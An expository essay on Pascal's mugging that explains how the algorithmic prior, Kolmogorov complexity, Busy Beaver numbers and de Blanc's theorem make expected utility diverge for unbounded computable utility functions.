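# Algorithmic priors, very large numbers and a stranger's claims

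## The algorithmic prior and the mugger's offer

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for a small sum of money and promises or threatens an outcome so enormous that even a minute chance he is telling the truth seems to outweigh the price. Most people would refuse, but a well-known mathematical account of rational belief, combined with the standard account of rational choice, appears to imply that they should pay.

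Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human rationality, described the case in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a computer program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The mugger is claiming that our universe is a simulation, like the Matrix in the 1999 film, and that he controls the computers outside it. The number 3↑↑↑↑3, written in computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation, is finite but has far more decimal digits than there are atoms in the known universe.

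The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should believe in God because an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any finite loss from believing, however improbable God is. Yudkowsky thought this wager easy to dismiss, because for every god who rewards belief one can imagine another who punishes it, such as a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. Since all these stakes are infinite, it is easy to argue that they cancel, but finite stakes don't cancel as easily. If refusing makes the deaths of 3↑↑↑↑3 people even slightly more probable than paying does, that difference, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs everything else in the calculation.

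He had discussed a variant of this problem with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff in the summer of 2006, and when he posed it a year later he had no "satisfactory resolution as yet". He was confident that he would keep his five dollars, and said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand them over, but he could not say what principle justified refusing. This bothered him mainly because of artificial intelligence. A person can dismiss the mugger without needing a reason, but a machine built to multiply probabilities by stakes would act on the result.

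Yudkowsky argues that the improbability of the mugger's story does not settle the matter. He grants that the story is far less probable than its few English words suggest. Our world would have to be a simulation, the environment running it would have to support arbitrarily large finite computations, and the mugger would need a way to communicate with an operator outside the simulation. The full hypothesis is long, and the theory Yudkowsky had in mind assigns long hypotheses exponentially small probabilities. But he says that multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible is long and then a 1 still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3. Checking this claim requires knowing how a description's length is measured and how that length determines a probability.

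### Programs that mark their own end

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite set of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program given to them as input. Readers lose little by picturing a universal machine as an ordinary programming language on a computer with unlimited memory. Once a universal machine is fixed, a natural measure of the complexity of any finite object a computer can print is the length of the shortest program that prints it on that machine.

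The programs must be self-delimiting, and the whole connection with probability depends on this condition. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, describes a self-delimiting machine as one that reads its input a symbol at a time, with no end-of-file marker, and must determine from the symbols already read whether to read another or to print its answer and stop. Therefore, no halting program can be the beginning of a longer one. For example, if the machine stops after reading 10, it never reaches the last bit of 101. Mathematicians call a set of strings with this property prefix-free.

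In an example from *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) give the numbers 1 to 4 the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. The message 0111100 can then only mean 1, 4, 2, 1, and someone reading from left to right can tell as they go where each codeword ends. This would not work if any binary string could be a codeword, since 0000 might be 00 followed by 00, or 0 followed by 000. A programming language can meet the condition by ending every program with the command END and using that command nowhere else, a convention that *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) adopts.

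The Kolmogorov complexity of x, or K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs x on the chosen universal machine U:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Leonid Levin, Péter Gács and Gregory Chaitin introduced this self-delimiting version in 1974 and 1975, according to the survey *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010). The idea of measuring complexity by program length is about a decade older.

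A string of a million zeros has very low complexity. The program only has to specify the number one million and the instruction to print that many zeros, and by the bound in Grünwald and Vitányi's paper the number takes about 29 bits in self-delimiting form, plus a fixed overhead for the instruction. A record of a million coin tosses is a different matter. There is always the program that contains the string and prints it, at a cost of slightly more than a million bits, and almost always nothing much better exists. At most one string in 1,024 has a program 10 bits shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs to go round. (No general procedure computes K, which makes trouble of its own for anyone who wants to use it, but the definition is perfectly precise.)

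### Why the weights sum to at most one

Suppose every program of n bits gets the weight 2^(−n), so that each extra bit halves the weight. These weights can serve as probabilities only if they add up to at most 1. If every binary string counts as a program, the sum grows without limit, because there are 2^n strings of length n and so the strings of each length add a total of 1.

For prefix-free programs the total stays at or below 1. This is the Kraft inequality, and the proof that Gács gives fits in a paragraph. Match each program p with the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with p. In the four-word code above, 0 corresponds to the interval from 0 to 1/2, 10 to the interval from 1/2 to 3/4, 110 to the interval from 3/4 to 7/8, and 111 to the rest. A program of n bits always takes up an interval of length 2^(−n), which is exactly its weight. Two of these intervals can overlap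 only if one program is the beginning of the other, and self-delimiting programs rule that out. So the intervals lie side by side inside a segment of length 1, and their lengths cannot add up to more than that:

Σ 2^(−length(p)) ≤ 1, summed over all halting programs p

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), which relies on this machinery, warns in an appendix against treating self-delimitation as a technicality that can be dropped. Without it, the link between short description and high probability no longer holds.

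### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed to take prior probabilities, the ones an agent holds before it has seen any evidence, from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine produce a given sequence. The easiest way to see what this amounts to is to replace the machine's input with a fair coin. Each time the machine needs a bit, toss the coin and feed in 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The chance that the tosses happen to spell out one particular program of n bits is 2^(−n), so the chance that the machine prints x and stops is

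P(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over every program p with U(p) = x

The formula for this algorithmic prior sums over all the programs for x, long and short, but the shortest one largely determines the sum. By the coding theorem, P(x) differs from 2^(−K(x)) by at most a constant factor, which is the same for every x. Gács remarks that this was not obvious in advance, because an object might have been probable by having a great many long descriptions. Any such object turns out to have a short description as well. Most writers therefore speak loosely of a prior of 2^(−K(x)).

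P sums to less than 1 over all outputs, because some sequences of tosses start a computation that never finishes and prints nothing. An assignment of weights whose total may be less than 1 is called a semimeasure. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, takes the shortfall seriously because an agent whose degrees of belief break the probability axioms can end up accepting a set of bets that guarantees a loss. He describes two remedies, rescaling the weights or treating the missing portion as the probability that the sequence of observations stops. The choice makes little difference to the mugging, because the trouble there comes from hypotheses with uncomfortably high weights, and rescaling only raises weights.

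To extend the prior from strings to hypotheses about the world, we can treat a hypothesis as a program that generates the observations it predicts. Neth uses a variant suited to this, which counts every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, even if the machine goes on printing forever. To predict what comes next, we compare the weights of the possible continuations. Gács's example is a sequence in which every second digit comes from π and the others are random. The predictor isn't given π in advance, but with enough data it assigns probability close to 1 to the correct digit of π when one is due, and close to one tenth to each digit when a random one is due. Marcus Hutter's *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* applies the idea to hypotheses directly, and gives each one a prior of 2 to the power of minus its Kolmogorov complexity.

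A theorem stated by Grünwald and Vitányi gives a good reason, apart from a taste for simplicity, to want such a prior. For any computable probability distribution f and every string x, the algorithmic prior of x is at least f(x) divided by 2^(K(f)), up to a constant factor. Suppose the world follows a law that takes 100 bits to describe. The probability that an agent using the algorithmic prior gives to what actually happens is then lower by a factor of at most about 2^100 than the probability given by an agent who knew the law from the start, and this limit does not grow with more data. To guarantee this for every computable law, the prior must give some weight to every computable hypothesis, including the mugger's story.

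All of this depends on a choice of universal machine, and the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

This is because U can run a translator. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a Java-to-LISP compiler, which turns any Java program into a LISP program when placed in front of it. The compiler has the same length whatever the program does. Solomonoff and Kolmogorov found the theorem independently.

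The constant deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because a difference of c bits in length changes the probability by a factor of 2^c, which is about 10^30 for c = 100. One can also rig a machine to print the text of *Hamlet* on reading a 1 and, on reading a 0, to run the remaining input as an ordinary universal machine would. This machine is also universal and adds only one bit to the complexity of everything else, but it gives *Hamlet* a weight of one half. Neth similarly points out that after ten zeros in a row, some universal machines give more weight to another zero and others to a switch to ones, depending on which operations are basic to the machine. The usual reply is that the predictions of different machines converge as data accumulate. That works for sunrises, but it helps less with a single decision about a place outside the simulation from which no data arrive. The theorem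 does show, however, that if the mugger's stakes can outgrow the weights on one universal machine without limit, they can do so on all of them, because moving from one given machine to another multiplies every weight by at most a fixed factor.

### Evidence in bits

When evidence comes in, Bayes' rule says how to revise the prior. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

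The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Since the algorithmic prior uses powers of two, it is convenient to count evidence in bits as well, with one bit for each doubling of the odds.

A hypothesis whose shortest description is 20 bits long has a prior of 2^(−20), or 1 in 1,048,576. At probabilities this small, the odds are practically the same number, so the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of 1,048,576 to bring the hypothesis to even odds. That is 20 bits of evidence, the same as the length of the description. If the hypothesis is that a coin has two heads, and the only alternative is that the coin is fair, each toss that comes up heads doubles the odds, because heads is twice as probable with a two-headed coin. Twenty heads in a row bring the odds to even, and one more makes the two-headed coin the favourite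 at 2 to 1. A hypothesis of 1,000 bits needs a likelihood ratio of about 10^301 to reach even odds.

On that reckoning, nobody should believe the mugger, and Yudkowsky never suggests that anyone should. But the mugger doesn't need to be believed. Even odds are a natural threshold for belief, but the standard theory of choice counts every possibility, however improbable.

### Expected utility and the up-arrow

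In that theory an agent has a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how good or bad it is. The expected utility of an action a is the average of those numbers, with each outcome o weighted by its probability if the agent takes the action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o given a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

The agent takes the action with the highest total, and no action is excluded for having a small chance of success. The agent therefore prefers a one-in-a-million chance of saving two million lives to the certainty of saving one.

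For the mugging, let one life be worth 1 unit, and suppose, purely for illustration, that five dollars spent elsewhere would do a thousandth of a unit of good. Let N be the number of people the mugger threatens, and d the amount by which refusing him raises the probability that they die. Paying has the higher expected utility whenever d × N is greater than 0.001. If he threatens ten people and d is one in a million, the product is 0.00001 and the agent keeps its money. With d held fixed, some larger N always reverses the verdict, provided that every additional life counts for as much as the one before. A utility function with that feature is unbounded: whatever finite value one names, some possible outcome exceeds it. (Unbounded utility also threatens to leave the sum over all outcomes without any finite value, but a single threat is enough to raise the present difficulty.)

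Knuth's notation gives the mugger his N. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Each further arrow repeats the operation before it. Two arrows make a tower of exponents, and one evaluates the tower from the top down:

3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

The order matters because working from the bottom up would give 27³, or 19,683. Adding one more level gives 3↑↑4, which is 3 raised to the power 7,625,597,484,987, a number with about 3.6 trillion digits.

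With three arrows, the height of the tower is also given by a tower. Yudkowsky writes 3↑↑↑3 as 3↑↑(3↑↑3), which is a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 levels high, where four levels had already produced trillions of digits. Four arrows repeat that step. The sequence starts with 3, and each later number is the value of a tower of threes whose height is the previous number. Counting the initial 3, the sequence has 3↑↑↑3 members, and the last is 3↑↑↑↑3. No physical quantity offers a helpful comparison. It matters for the mugging that the rule for the arrows takes a few lines of code and that a person can utter the threat in one breath.

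The algorithmic prior and the utility function depend on different features of a hypothesis. The prior depends on the length of a program, and the utility depends on what happens when the program runs, including how many people live or die in it. In everyday cases, utility rarely grows much faster than the prior shrinks. But a short program can describe an enormous outcome, and adding a few symbols can increase that outcome by a larger factor than it reduces the prior. A hypothesis of 1,000 bits has a weight of about 10^(−301), which is small enough to make a threat against 3↑↑3 people negligible but far too large to do the same for 3↑↑4. To offset 3↑↑4 by length alone, the mugger's story would have to take some 12 trillion bits to describe, enough to fill a 1.5-terabyte disk. The number he cites when asking for five dollars, 3↑↑↑↑3, is far larger still.

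## How much probability the prior gives to a very large number

A story would have to be about 12 trillion bits long for its length alone to offset a threat against 3↑↑4 people, yet a program of only 39 bits can produce the number 3↑↑4. A number picked at random from those below 3↑↑4 almost certainly has trillions of digits and no description much shorter than those digits, so the algorithmic prior gives it a correspondingly tiny weight. The mugger relies on rare exceptions like 3↑↑4, which have short descriptions.

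### Numbers without a short definition

Writing a number n in binary takes about log2 n digits, which is 20 for a number near a million and about 3,322 for a number with a thousand decimal digits. A self-delimiting program must also convey where those digits end. *Algorithmic Chaos* bounds this extra cost. If C(n) is the length of the shortest program for n when programs need not mark their own end, then, give or take a constant that depends on the machine,

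K(n) ≤ C(n) + 2 log2 C(n) + 1

*Algorithmic Chaos* puts K(n) for a typical thousand-digit number at about 24 bits more than log2 n, which is about 3,322 bits. So K(n) is usually slightly more than log2 n. The coding theorem, which *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) proves for natural numbers as well as strings, then implies that the prior gives such a number a weight of roughly 1/n.

The typical weight of a number n must fall slightly faster than 1/n, because the weights of all the numbers add up to at most 1, while the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The bits that mark the end of the program account for the difference.

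Suppose n lives are at stake, where n is a typical number. Multiplying n by its weight gives roughly one life or less, however large n is. If this were true of every large number, the mugger would gain nothing by threatening more people.

### Numbers with a short definition

Some numbers have descriptions far shorter than their digits. We can see how short by using the lambda calculus, a very bare programming language that the logician Alonzo Church devised around 1930. Everything in it is a function, including the numbers. The number 3, for example, is the instruction to apply some function three times. BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus*, a page by a community of researchers and amateurs who study small programs, gives a self-delimiting way to write such functions in bits. In this encoding, the number n, written out directly, takes 5n + 6 bits, so 3 takes 21 bits and 10 takes 56.

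In this language, applying one number to another raises one of them to the power of the other. A 35-bit program that chains three 3s together therefore outputs 3↑↑3, or 7,625,597,484,987. Adding another 3 to the chain gives 3↑↑4 and takes four more bits, because the program can refer back to the 3 it already has. Those four bits divide the weight by 16 and increase the output from 13 digits to 3.6 trillion digits.

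Getting to 3↑↑↑3 takes 52 bits by the same rules:

(λt. t t t (λx. x t) (λx. x)) 3

Here t stands for 3. The opening "t t t" computes 3↑↑3, which is 7,625,597,484,987. This is the number of times to repeat the operation "λx. x t", which turns any number x into 3 to the power x. The last part is a neutral starting point. The repetitions build a tower of that many threes, which is 3↑↑↑3.

So 3↑↑↑3 has a weight of at least 2^(−52), or about 2 × 10^(−16). There are 9 × 10^999 numbers with a thousand digits, and their weights sum to at most 1, so their average weight is at most about 10^(−1000). At most one in a thousand of them can have more than a thousand times that average. 3↑↑↑3 is therefore more than 10^980 times as probable as at least 99.9 percent of thousand-digit numbers, although it is far larger than any of them. Switching to another universal machine could reverse this only if the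 translator between the two machines were more than 3,200 bits long.

The prior therefore doesn't decrease steadily as n grows. It falls roughly as 1/n among typical numbers but jumps up at every number with a short definition, and these jumps continue however large n gets.

The prior also gives weight to numbers near such a number, because they can have short programs too. A program for 3↑↑↑3 + 17 can combine programs for 3↑↑↑3 and 17 with an instruction to add them, which takes at most a few dozen extra bits. *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects* (2026) uses a similar construction in a proof. If an enormous number has a description of *m* bits, extending it with *a* random bits yields about 2^*a* different numbers, each of which takes roughly *a* more bits to describe. Their combined weight is 2^(−*m*) reduced only by a power of *a*. A hypothesis about an enormous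 population thus doesn't depend on the population being a suspiciously round number.

### Four stakes compared

A googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros. The table gives the length of one explicit lambda-calculus program for each of four numbers, the weight that this program alone contributes, and the product of that weight and the number. The last column gives the description length at which this product would equal 1.

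| Number n | Program length | Weight | Weight × n | Length that would cancel n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 107 bits | 6 × 10^(−33) | 6 × 10^(−15) | 60 bits |
| Googol, 10^100 | 84 bits | 5 × 10^(−26) | 5 × 10^74 | 332 bits |
| Googolplex, 10^(10^100) | 88 bits | 3 × 10^(−27) | A googolplex with about 26 fewer zeros | 3.3 × 10^100 bits |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 52 bits | 2 × 10^(−16) | Still a tower of some 7.6 trillion levels | More than 3↑↑7,625,597,484,986 bits |

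The lengths are upper bounds on K(n), since somebody may find a shorter program, and the weights are lower bounds for the same reason. The order of the first three rows is partly an accident of the language. Lambda calculus has no decimal digits and must build the number ten from scratch, which is expensive. A machine that accepts binary digits directly could store 10^18 in about 73 bits plus a fixed overhead. (There is also a technicality about universality. Tromp (2026), in *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits*, explains that programs in this language must be able to carry raw data before the language is optimal in the sense of the invariance theorem. Allowing this costs each program above two more bits, which divides its weight by four.)

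No such adjustment changes the conclusion for the bottom two rows. Making the googolplex program a thousand or even a billion bits longer removes only a tiny fraction of the zeros from a number that has a googol of them.

The program for a googol is 84 bits long, about a quarter of the 332 bits needed to cancel the number's size. The complexity of the number therefore does not by itself protect anyone from a mugger who threatens a googol people. The rest of his story would have to add the other 248 bits.

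### The cost of a world with n people in it

The mugger's hypothesis is about a world, so we need the length of a program that generates one. Suppose somebody writes a program for the mugger's world, with its laws of physics, its simulated people and his power over them, but leaves the number of people blank. Call the length of this machinery M. To fill the blank, place the shortest program for n directly after it. Both parts are self-delimiting, so the computer can tell where the machinery ends and the number begins. The joint also needs a short instruction that runs the second part and hands the result to the first, at a cost of c bits. Therefore

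K(world with n people) ≤ M + K(n) + c

Neither M nor c depends on n. Describing the outer universe, the mugger's mind and the link between them takes the same number of bits whether he threatens ten people or 3↑↑↑3.

A short program can generate 3↑↑↑3 different people in turn, just as a short program can print the digits of π for as long as one likes. If each person instead needed a separate description, the length of the full description would be proportional to the population, and the problem would end. The prior penalizes the length of the program. As Yudkowsky pointed out in *Pascal's Mugging*, it does not penalize the time or memory needed to run it, and some proposed repairs start from this omission.

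The formula gives only an upper limit on a world's complexity, because the whole world may have a shorter description than its parts combined. Simple laws might happen to produce an enormous population without its size being specified separately. There is also a lower limit, because a program that generates a world and then counts its inhabitants is a description of n. K(n) therefore cannot exceed the complexity of the world by more than the length of the counting routine. A world with a typical thousand-digit population has a complexity of at least about 3,300 bits, less the few needed for counting, so its prior weight roughly cancels the size of its population.

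### When the penalty is enough

In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky returns to his thought experiment and changes the threat to an offer to save lives. One reply he considers, to a mugger who offers to save a googol people, is that the story's prior is below 10^(−100). That requires a complexity of more than 332 bits, which the story plausibly has once someone writes it out formally, including the laws of the outer universe and the state of mind that would lead someone to make such an offer. He compares the story to Thor, who sounds like a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations, although a program that simulates a thinking god is much longer than one that solves the equations.

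The estimate seems safe, because 332 bits is about forty characters of ordinary text, and nobody has come close to specifying a universe and a mind in so little text. For a googolplex, the same reply would need a story on the order of a googol bits long. Yudkowsky notes that this is a hundred billion billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe, and he does not think anyone can seriously claim that a story is that long.

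His general rule is that the stakes need at least two exponentiations to outgrow the penalty. Suppose, ignoring small overheads, that a description uses 20 bits to specify a number. If the bits are binary digits, the number can reach about a million. The description's weight is about one in a million, so the two cancel, as they do for any other number of bits. If the bits encode an exponent instead, the number can reach 2 to the power of about a million, which has more than 300,000 digits, at the same weight. With plain digits, the stakes grow exponentially with the length of the description and the weight shrinks at the same rate, but a second exponentiation makes the stakes grow faster than the weight shrinks.

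The rule concerns rates of growth and does not mark out one number as the point where trouble starts. That point depends on M. If the mugger's machinery takes a million bits, the penalty absorbs any stakes up to about 10^301,000. He then only has to say "ten to the power of a million", which adds a hundred or so bits to the description and leaves a product of nearly 10^700,000. (His saying it raises a further question, about what hearing a number does to the cost of describing it.)

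In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the mugging, a dialogue published in a philosophy journal in 2009, the penalty can easily offset the size of the offer. According to *Pascal's Muggle*, his mugger offers a quintillion (10^18) days of happiness. If the mugger's story is 60 bits long, the expected value of that offer is about one day, and at 100 bits it is less than a trillionth of a day. Yudkowsky says he would happily give odds of less than 1 in 10^18 that a random person controls the simulation we live in. Bostrom's case is a problem for anyone who thinks the offer more probable than that, but not for the algorithmic prior.

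The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, and a penalty of 266 bits would cancel a number that large. Yudkowsky also argues that hypotheses about the observable universe, taken at face value, should not produce the difficulty he had in mind. He regrets coining the phrase "Pascal's mugging" because people came to use it for any charitable appeal with high stakes, even when nobody had shown that the probability was low.

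### The largest number a short program can name

How far can a mugger get with a given number of bits? The answer is a function that *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (2017) defines for self-delimiting programs in terms of K:

B(k) = the largest n with K(n) ≤ k

This is one form of the Busy Beaver function. K gives the length of a number's shortest program, and B goes in the other direction, from a length to the largest number that a program of at most that length can output.

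B eventually outgrows every computable function. Let f be any computable function. A program for f(k) + 1 needs a fixed number of bits to encode f and little more than log2 k bits to specify k. For large enough k the total is less than k, so f(k) + 1 is among the numbers that k bits can name, and B(k) is larger than f(k). Up-arrows with any fixed number of arrows are computable, as is any faster notation with a mechanical rule for working it out, so B eventually outgrows them too.

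Tibor Radó introduced the original version in 1962. It measures a Turing machine by its number of states, the internal conditions that determine what the machine does next. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state, two-symbol machine can take before it halts, starting from a tape of zeros. Tromp counts about ten bits per state for small machines, so a five-state machine takes about as many bits as the program for 3↑↑↑3 above.

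*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that BB(5) is 47,176,870, the first new Busy Beaver value established in over forty years. The proof enumerates 181,385,789 machines and determines whether each one halts. Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step, checked the result. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the machine that attains this value in 1989, but nobody could rule out a longer-running one until 2024.

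One more state takes the function far outside anything physical. In June 2025 a contributor who goes by the name mxdys showed that BB(6) exceeds a tower of ten million tens, and then, as Quanta Magazine (2025) reported, broke the record again nine days later. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, gives the newer bound as

BB(6) > 2↑↑(2↑↑(2↑↑9))

He mentions a Coq proof only for the earlier bound, so the tower of ten million tens is the safer figure. The choice matters here because 3↑↑↑3, a tower of more than seven trillion threes, lies between the two bounds. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still lists the second machine as the champion. The exact value of BB(6) may remain unknown for a long time, since finding it requires deciding whether a six-state machine called Antihydra ever halts. That question resembles the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem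 about repeated arithmetic.

In lambda calculus, the maximum output grows even faster with program length. BusyBeaverWiki lists the longest output, in bits, of any halting program of a given bit length. A 34-bit program can produce 327,686 bits of output. The maximum for 36-bit programs is more than 10^77 bits, and the best 40-bit program found so far produces roughly 10↑↑↑16 bits.

One 49-bit program outputs a number larger than Graham's number, which the science writer Martin Gardner once called the largest number ever used in a serious mathematical proof. Graham's number is the last in a sequence of 64 numbers. The first is the mugger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3, and each later number is written as two threes with arrows between them, where the number of arrows equals the previous number in the sequence.

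The program came out of a puzzle contest, in which a user called Patcail answered a challenge to beat Graham's number with the shortest program and another, 2014MELO03, shortened the answer. Tromp's proof that it works has not been peer reviewed, but it consists of three short lemmas that a reader can check. He shows that the program applies a function 2↑↑6 times, starting from the number 2. Two applications turn any number n above 1 into something larger than the number with n arrows between two threes, so they increase n by more than one replacement does. Graham's number needs 64 replacements, and 2↑↑6 is 2 to the power of 2^65,536.

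The prior thus gives a weight of at least 2^(−49), or about 1 in 563 trillion, to a single number above Graham's. Describing such a number with a Turing machine takes more bits. The smallest machine claimed to exceed Graham's number has 14 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Graham's number*, which warns that most results of this kind are self-reported. Tromp puts a machine of that size at 168 bits, and has bet a fellow researcher $1,000 that nobody will prove within ten years that seven states are enough. The weight at 168 bits is smaller than the weight at 49 bits by a factor of nearly 10^36, but Graham's number divided by 10^36 is still far larger than 3↑↑↑↑3.

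## Why expected utility has no finite value

Graham's number multiplied by its prior weight is enormous but finite. But expected utility is a sum over all possible outcomes, and infinitely many large numbers have definitions that are short relative to their size. If an agent has an algorithmic prior and a utility function that is both computable and unbounded, the sum has no finite value. The agent cannot use expected utility to compare its actions, even if no stranger ever asks it for money.

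### A proof in a few lines

Suppose the possible outcomes are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and outcome n has prior weight 2^(−K(n)) and utility U(n). Suppose also that U is never negative, has no upper limit, and is computable, meaning that some program calculates U(n) for any n.

For each positive integer k, let n_k be the smallest n with U(n) ≥ k². A program can find n_k by computing U(0), U(1), U(2) and so on until a value is at least k². The search always ends because U is unbounded. The program consists of k and some fixed instructions, so K(n_k) exceeds K(k) by at most a constant.

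K(k) is small. The fractions 1/k² add up to a finite total, so after rescaling they form a computable probability distribution. The prior can be at most a constant factor below it, by the property that *Information vs Dimension* (2024) states for natural numbers. K(k) is therefore at most 2 log2 k plus a constant, and for some positive c that does not depend on k,

2^(−K(n_k)) × U(n_k) ≥ (c/k²) × k² = c

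No single outcome has a utility above every k², so the sequence n_k includes infinitely many different outcomes. The sum therefore has infinitely many terms of at least c, so it is infinite.

If each life counts for 1, the outcomes in this proof are the perfect squares. A square takes about half as many bits to describe as a typical number of its size, and that saving is enough for the proof to work. Faster-growing thresholds give much larger terms. With 2^(2^k) in place of k², the k-th term is at least c × 2^(2^k)/k², which for k = 10 is more than 10^306 times c.

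The proof also works no matter how slowly U grows. Suppose an agent values n lives at only log2(log2 n), so a utility of 100 requires 2^(2^100) lives. The search for n_k then passes through far more numbers, but the search program is hardly any longer.

The fixed number of bits needed to describe the mugger's world makes no difference either. If it is a million, every term shrinks by a factor of about 10^301,030, but infinitely many terms of the same positive size still add up to infinity.

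Another proof shows better what causes the trouble. The guarantee just used also covers distributions that a program can only approximate from below, as Grünwald and Vitányi state. Suppose the expected utility were a finite number d. Dividing each product U(n) × 2^(−K(n)) by d would then give a set of weights that add up to 1. A program could approximate them from below, by running more and more programs and lowering its estimate of K(n) whenever it found a shorter one for n. So for some constant C and every n,

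U(n) × 2^(−K(n)) / d ≤ C × 2^(−K(n))

Cancelling 2^(−K(n)) leaves U(n) ≤ C × d, which contradicts the assumption that U is unbounded. Tadaki (2008) uses an argument of this form for some related sums in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*. The algorithmic prior was attractive because it never falls more than a constant factor below any computable rival. This same property makes its weights shrink too slowly to give any computable, unbounded utility a finite expected value.

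### De Blanc's theorem

The complexity penalty halves the weight for each extra bit, but even much harsher penalties fail to give expected utility a finite value. Peter de Blanc, who had discussed a variant of the mugging with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved this in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007).

In his model, the environment is an unknown function that takes a natural number, the agent's action, and returns another natural number, which is what the agent observes. The agent has tried finitely many actions and recorded the responses. Its hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with this record. Utility depends on the response, so the expected utility of an untried action k is

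EU(k) = Σ p(f) × U(f(k)), summed over all hypotheses f

The theorem needs two conditions. First, given a numbered list of all programs, φ_0, φ_1, φ_2 and so on, some computable function must assign each program that is a hypothesis a positive number no larger than that hypothesis's probability. The probabilities themselves need not be computable. Second, the absolute value of U must be at least as large as some unbounded computable function. Any computable, unbounded U meets this condition, because its own absolute value can serve as that function.

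The algorithmic prior satisfies the first condition, but so do priors that penalise length far more severely. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) gives an example in which program number i has a weight proportional to 2^(−i). If the list runs from shorter programs to longer ones, a 20-bit program can be as far down as number two million. Its weight is then a decimal point followed by some 600,000 zeros, compared with about one in a million under the algorithmic prior. The weight of the 52-bit program for 3↑↑↑3 could have 2.7 quadrillion zeros after the decimal point, but even that is far too few to offset a tower of 7.6 trillion threes.

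To prove that the sum diverges under all these priors, fix an untried action k. Let D(x) be the largest number that any of the programs φ_0 to φ_x returns when given k, ignoring those that never halt. De Blanc calls this function B and compares it to the Busy Beaver numbers, but it limits programs by their position in the list, whereas the Busy Beaver function above limits them by length.

He first shows that for every computable function f, D(x) is greater than f(x) for infinitely many x. Suppose instead that D exceeded some f only finitely often. Then adding a large enough constant to f would give a computable function F that is greater than D everywhere. By a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, a program can use its own number in the list, so there is a program, say number m, that ignores its input and returns F(m). But D(m) is the largest result among the programs up to and including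 number m, so D(m) is at least F(m). This contradicts F being greater than D everywhere.

De Blanc then turns large numbers into large utilities by building an environment from any program φ_n. The environment gives the recorded responses to actions the agent has already tried. For any other action, it runs φ_n on k and returns the first number whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as φ_n's result. Writing this environment down only requires pasting the text of φ_n into a template, so one can compute its place in the list and the lower bound on its probability without running φ_n or knowing whether it halts.

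Let q(x) be the largest reciprocal of this lower bound among the environments built from φ_0 to φ_x. Since q is computable, D(x) is at least q(x) for infinitely many x. For each such x, one of the programs φ_0 to φ_x returns D(x), and the environment built from it has a utility of at least D(x) in absolute value and a probability of at least 1/q(x). Its term in the sum is therefore at least 1 in absolute value. Since D grows without limit, infinitely many different environments have such terms, so the series cannot converge.

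(De Blanc says that every environment built this way is a hypothesis, which is true only if φ_n halts on k. The slip is harmless. The proof needs only programs that do halt, and q can skip any environment whose lower bound is zero.)

The stakes thus grow faster than any penalty computable from a program's text. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

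The expected utility of every untried action is plus infinity if utility is never negative, and undefined if utility is unbounded in both directions. The Pasadena game is a milder case of an undefined expected value. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n when n is odd and loses the same amount when n is even. The terms of the expected value are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. They add up to about 0.69 in the order of the tosses, but reordering them can give any total. Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* lists this game among the distributions that would leave the expected moral value of the future undefined. The game's terms shrink towards zero, whereas infinitely many terms in de Blanc's series have a size of 1 or more, so no order gives that series a finite total.

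### Repeated interaction

The agent in the 2007 theorem considers a single action. In the 2009 paper, the agent and the environment take turns indefinitely, and each perception can depend on everything the agent has done so far. The agent chooses a policy, a rule for picking the next action based on the history, and its utility function assigns a number to the entire infinite sequence of perceptions.

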